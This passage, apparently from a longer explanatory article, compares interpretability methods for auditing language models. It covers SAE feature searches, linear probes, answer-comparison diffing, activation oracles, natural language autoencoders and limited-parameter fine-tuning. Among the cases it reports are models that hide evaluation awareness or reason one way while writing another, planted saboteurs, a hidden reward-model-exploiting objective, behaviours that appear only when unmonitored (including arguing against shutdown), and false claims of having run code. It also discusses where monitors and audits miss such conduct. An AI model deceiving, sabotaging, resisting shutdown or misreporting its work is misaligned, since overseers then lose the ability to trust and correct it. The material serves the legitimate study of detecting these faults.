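Developers now use features alongside other tools. To audit Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic also used activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes features for panic, frustration and anxiety that were active when the model worked out one answer but kept writing another. This finding was part of a study of the model's welfare, and the features don't show that the model felt anything.

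Once Anthropic knew that evaluation awareness mattered, it could use labelled methods to study it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos Preview with a linear probe. For Claude Opus 4.7, it suppressed awareness with three contrastive vectors and found that this had a modest effect on deception, slightly larger than in earlier models.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its summary of results, it reports that the model sometimes acts recklessly for a user's benefit and that "our interpretability analyses indicate" that the model is aware of transgressing. The summary doesn't tie this awareness to SAE features. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5.

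In the documented cases where feature searches affected a decision, developers changed how they trained the model. Anthropic's best-known release decision, to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, was instead based on the model's ability to find serious security flaws in widely used software, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*.

OpenAI also used large SAEs in its work on persona features and latent attribution, described earlier, but to study faults it already knew about. Google DeepMind's public SAEs let outsiders search its open Gemma models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used prompts to test how well Sonnet 4.5 could recognise evaluations. None of these was an open-ended feature search of a production model before release, though a developer could have run one without publishing it.

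### What caught the overt saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues describe a January 2026 test in which Anthropic audited three saboteurs and two harmless models, so its verdicts could be checked. The audit succeeded, but it relied on the models' behaviour and so provides no evidence about SAE features. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 starting instructions, and a researcher had two hours to read its reports and decide which models were saboteurs.

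The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its overall summaries and average scores didn't show it. For example, a model that scores 10 for misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts and 2 in the rest averages 2.08, almost the same as a model that always scores 2. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

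Ranking features by average activation, as the Sonnet 4.5 comparison did, has the same weakness. The Mythos Preview monitor used maximum activations instead, but it covered only the features someone chose to watch.

### Evidence without an answer key

System cards provide evidence about models that millions of people use, which experiments with planted behaviours can't. Developers can also compare snapshots of a model and search its training data, which few outsiders can do. Some results count against the developer's own tests, such as Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised its tests. Anthropic had little to gain from showing this, so selective reporting is a less likely explanation for such results.

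Nobody can count what these audits missed, because there is no known answer to check them against. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but says this doesn't rule out strategic deception. There is no success rate for judging how reassuring that result is. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic presents only a few of many transcripts, so readers can't tell how often the same features were active for innocent reasons.

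Outsiders usually can't check developers' audits, because they have neither the models' activations nor the SAEs. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a blog post, objects that most of the evaluation in that card is Claude evaluating Claude, and that outside testers get only days. Claude also helped filter the flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview, and could have discarded the same kind of misbehaviour it fails to recognise in itself. The published rankings for Sonnet 4.5 partly make up for outsiders' lack of access by letting them see the features that the researchers passed over.

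Anthropic could measure the method's success rate with models it already has. The three sabotaging models and one of the harmless models all started from the same version of Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who don't know which model is which could compare each one with that version to see whether features for sabotage rank at the top of the list for the sabotaging models and low for the harmless one.

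## Do simpler or newer methods find more?

A success rate for feature searches would help the bank's auditor most if other methods had success rates to compare it with. When the auditor already suspects a particular concept, the main alternative is a linear probe. Otherwise, a language model can compare the assistant's answers with another model's, or describe the assistant's activations in words.

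### Probes for known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with raw activations on 113 tasks and found that the features gave no advantage. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token of each text, chose the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between texts with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on those features. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the activations themselves.

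They tested whether an SAE would help someone who already had the other five methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on one set of texts, then measured it on a second set. Under this rule, adding a method can lower the score on the second set. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the first set and 0.89 on the second, while an SAE classifier scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone with both will pick the SAE classifier and end up with 0.87 instead of 0.89.

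With plenty of training data, the rule picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave the SAE a meaningful advantage on average. When the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, for example in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than a plain probe.

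Feature names helped a little. A classifier for the phrase "living room" used eight features, which a language model ranked by how relevant their names were. The feature for mentions of living rooms came first, and the one for materials for scientific experiments came last. Keeping only the first feature raised the classifier's score on the altered texts by 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Keeping only the top-ranked feature also worked on a second task, but a third seemed to need all eight features.

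Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs again did worse than linear probes. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority in 2025, partly because of this result.

### Does searching for unknown concepts answer the objection?

The usual reply, which *Position* also makes, is that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody has labelled. In the online discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiments give little evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers than a probe.

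Another participant pointed out that a model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it. A feature that captures the model's version would then score lower than a probe on the benchmark, but it might better predict whether the model refuses a request. Auditors care more about predicting refusals, so that would have been a fairer test.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the concept. If a dictionary has no clean feature for harmful intent, an obvious concept to look for, an auditor has less reason to rely on it to find unexpected ones. The team member also said that the probing result was only one reason for losing confidence. Others included absorption and the difficulty of finding any practical task where SAEs clearly outperform other methods.

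SAEs also failed to beat simpler methods on some tasks that were closer to discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find misleading cues and poor-quality data in their datasets. This looked promising at first, but they then got similar results with simple methods that don't use an SAE. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, their informal account of the project, describes a recurring pattern in which each apparent advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

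Marks also doubts that discovery accounts for most of interpretability's value. He puts only about 35% of the expected value on problems nobody anticipated, and more on problems people know about but can't isolate with data. His example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies on gender. Researchers removed features related to gender without labelled examples of gender. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

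The reply is therefore only a partial answer, and the rest depends on how SAEs compare with other methods that need no labelled concept.

### Language models that compare answers

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, an SAE attached to a "reader" model found larger differences between models than a language model did by reading their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the contest with a stronger competitor:

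1. A language model reads two models' answers to the same prompt and lists the differences.
2. A clustering program groups similar differences from 1,000 prompts.
3. A language model sums up each group as one hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".
4. The hypothesis is assigned to whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the group.

Both methods need only the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues judged the resulting hypotheses by three criteria: whether they hold for new answers, whether they are interesting, and whether they are neither too narrow nor too vague. For the first, a judge model read answers to 500 new prompts and produced two numbers:

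frequency = share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies

accuracy = share of those on which it names the right model

Three other language models rated interest and abstraction from 1 to 5.

In one comparison, which resembles the bank's problem, the researchers compared an ordinary Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the fine-tuned version gave harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis was that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. One of the SAE's hypotheses was that it uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The harmful-advice hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned version's answers were much shorter,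 averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods showed that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this (13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%). In the SAE method's results, the change appeared as more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. Only the SAE method explicitly identified the newer version's greater use of mathematical notation.

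Across the three comparisons, the SAE method and the simpler language model method scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. An auditor can usually act on "gives harmful advice" more easily than on a change in connecting words, so the simpler method seems better to try first. The SAE method is more useful for finding small details of wording and format.

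Neither method succeeded in the third comparison, which used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both found side effects of the training, such as shorter and poorer answers. The assumption never showed in the answers, because few of the prompts could have elicited it. Cywiński and colleagues had more success with similar models when they read features from the models' own activations, although their auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues' result therefore applies to SAEs that read a model's answers. An SAE trained on the model's own activations could still find things that don't appear in its answers.

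### Describing activations in words

Two newer methods also interpret activations, but describe them in ordinary language instead of using a dictionary of features. The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its training uses activations from contexts that make the answer known, such as a conversation in which the other model has just agreed to write about quantum mechanics. An auditor can then ask the oracle whether the other model believes it is being tested, without collecting labelled examples of that belief.

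The drawback of questioning an oracle is that the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the question could raise or lower their scores by 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation involving memorable brand names.

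The natural language autoencoder (NLA), the main subject of their paper, needs no question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both models to make this small:

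average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

An SAE is trained for the same goal but uses a list of feature strengths instead of text. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an explained variance of 0.6–0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers gave both models preliminary training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations. This alone gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4. During main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style. In some early runs without preliminary training, explained variance rose while the text turned to gibberish.

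### Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions also referred to the language of the reply early on.

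This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is one of the best cases for searching without labels, because nobody had thought to ask about the user's nationality and the researchers could confirm the explanation independently in the training data.

The NLA also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers took the NLA's descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's answers, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of transcripts counted as aware in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for a popular coding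 benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare one set of transcripts with another. The measure moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

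### Finding a hidden objective without the training data

The most direct comparison with SAEs comes from Anthropic's auditing game, this time played on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training included invented research papers describing 52 biases of reward models, and it had learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An investigator agent won if it discovered that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in its scoring, but not if it only listed the habits.

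The agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These figures come from Anthropic's summary, and a chart in the technical paper shows the same result. With the SAE, the agent found individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

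At a 12% success rate, a single run will usually fail, but 18 runs would have a 90% chance of at least one success if they were independent (1 − 0.88¹⁸). The auditor would still have to recognise the one or two correct reports among many wrong ones.

Two choices in the setup favoured the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on general text and applied them at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the bias behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

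The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained what the target had learned from the invented papers. It might have recalled the papers for any recipe, whether or not the activation contained the idea. Even then, its output would have given the auditor some correct information about the target's training. The researchers could find out how much came from the activations by giving the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku, which was not trained on the papers.

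The NLA's advantage also depended on what else the agent could search. When the agent could search only the pre-training text, it easily found the invented papers there, and the NLA added nothing. The bank's auditor should therefore ask for the training data before paying for an NLA.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation. Suppose a description claims that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the second, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could then have little effect on the reconstruction score.

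In the extreme case, the two models could use a code. If the verbalizer always wrote "dogs" for baking recipes and "trains" for tax law, the reconstructor could learn the code and rebuild the activations well, even though every description would be false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online study of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, tested a natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose preliminary training used deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After the main training, this NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's figure was also low, and had fallen from 21% before the main training.

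The NLAs for Claude may be more reliable, since they are based on much larger models and their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But this also means that the descriptions did not become more truthful as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text the model had read. Claims about what the model is thinking, which matter more in an audit, have not been tested this way.

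Slava Chalnev independently developed a version of the method that shows the same gap between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that this version's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

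Steering provides stronger evidence than reconstruction. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the NLA's description included "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the same way made the model more likely to give an odd number.

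Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that the activation affects the answer, but they argue that the activation could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They make a similar argument about evaluation awareness. A representation of artificial-looking prompts would also change when the wording became more realistic, even if the model had no beliefs about tests.

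SAEs have a similar weakness, because their training doesn't check feature names either. But an SAE feature follows a fixed rule, so an auditor can run it on thousands of new texts and count how often its name is wrong. An NLA writes a new description each time, and may describe the same activation differently, so the auditor has to turn each important claim into a prediction about the model, as the researchers did when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

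Some descriptions deserve more trust than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes two typical errors of oracles and NLAs, losing details of the source and adding plausible ones that the activation doesn't support. The second error is more dangerous in an audit, because a language model can make up a convincing suspicious thought.

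### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can use an even simpler method that needs no dictionary. The auditor runs the same texts through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the differences.

Averaging over many tokens can reveal a change too small to see on any one of them. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to every activation along some direction, while the other differences along that direction vary randomly between tokens with a standard deviation of 2. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.02 (2/√10,000), so the 0.1 stands out. The texts can be unrelated to the training. This probably explains how the agent cited by *AuditBench* could infer the subject of a model's training from such differences.

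A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe activation differences in words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on activation differences improved the results on models not used in that training. An NLA trained for the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model. A bank with several assistants built on one model might therefore need only one NLA.

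Training a model to keep a secret word is a narrow change, though. Training on many subjects at once would add many directions to the average, and the one that matters might be only a small part of it. Averaging would also dilute the effect of a behaviour that changes activations only after a rare trigger.

### Fine-tuning a few parameters

None of these methods helps much if the audit texts don't contain the behaviour's trigger and the behaviour leaves no trace without it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, for an auditor who suspects a particular behaviour. The auditor writes a few hundred examples of the behaviour without any trigger, then briefly trains the model on them, changing only a random share of the trainable parameters (usually 3–25%). A model that already has the behaviour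 in some hidden situation should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that doesn't.

The result is a ratio:

R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after training all the parameters)

If limited training raises the suspect model's score to 48 and full training raises it to 80, R is 0.6. If the same steps give a control model scores of 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, and the gap suggests that the suspect model already had the behaviour. The auditor has to try training several different shares of the parameters, because neither model learns anything when too few are trained, and both learn the behaviour when all of them are.

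Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, such as flattery and arguing against being shut down, in copies of Qwen3-8B. Each appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks, none using that trigger, brought out the behaviours no more often in these models than in harmless controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished the models from their controls for all five behaviours.

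The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on. Here the training examples only resembled the planted behaviour. For the model with planted scepticism of AI regulation, the examples contained dismissals of internal safety checks and calls for rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their planted behaviour clearly, so the method might do worse on the other *AuditBench* models.

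A third test used a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This approach is attractive for the mortgage assistant that favours expensive loans when a customer mentions a certain broker, because the auditor doesn't need to know about the broker. But an assistant trained on mortgage conversations might learn any loan advice faster than a general model. A good control would be a different bad behaviour in the same field, such as recommending needlessly long repayment periods.

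Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses behaviours or raises false alarms, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, and it tests only behaviours the auditor has thought of. A feature search could suggest some of the behaviours to test.

### Access, cost and errors

The methods differ in what an auditor needs, and in how their mistakes come to light:

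| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost | How to check a finding | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Labelling | New labelled examples | Learns a cue that accompanies the concept |
| SAE search | Activations and suitable texts | Training an SAE for each model | New texts, steering and ablation | Missing feature or misleading name |
| Language model comparing answers | Answers from two models | Reading every pair of answers | Count the behaviour in new answers | Misses whatever the answers don't show |
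| Activation difference | Activations from both models | Small, unless an NLA describes it | Test the suspected change in the model | Reflects the subject of training, not a fault |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Training an oracle | Reword the question, then test the answer | Plausible guess prompted by the question |
| NLA | Activations and suitable texts | Training two large models | Turn claims into predictions and test them | Invented details |
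| Limited fine-tuning | Ability to train the model, examples and controls | Several short training runs | Other models and behaviours as controls | Mistakes ease of learning for a hidden habit |

SAEs compare best with NLAs on compute. The main training of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 powerful GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript then requires generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts or for monitoring a whole training run, and suggest that SAEs or linear probes might scale to these uses. By comparison, a single limited fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 14–89 minutes on one GPU, although each suspected behaviour needs several runs.

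No study has yet tested all these methods on the same models. For the bank, the simplest first step is to have a language model compare the assistant's answers with those of the model it was built on, since this needs no access to activations and works about as well as applying an SAE to the same answers. If the cause doesn't show in the answers, the auditor could run an SAE over all the conversations and use the NLA only on the few passages where suspicious features are active.
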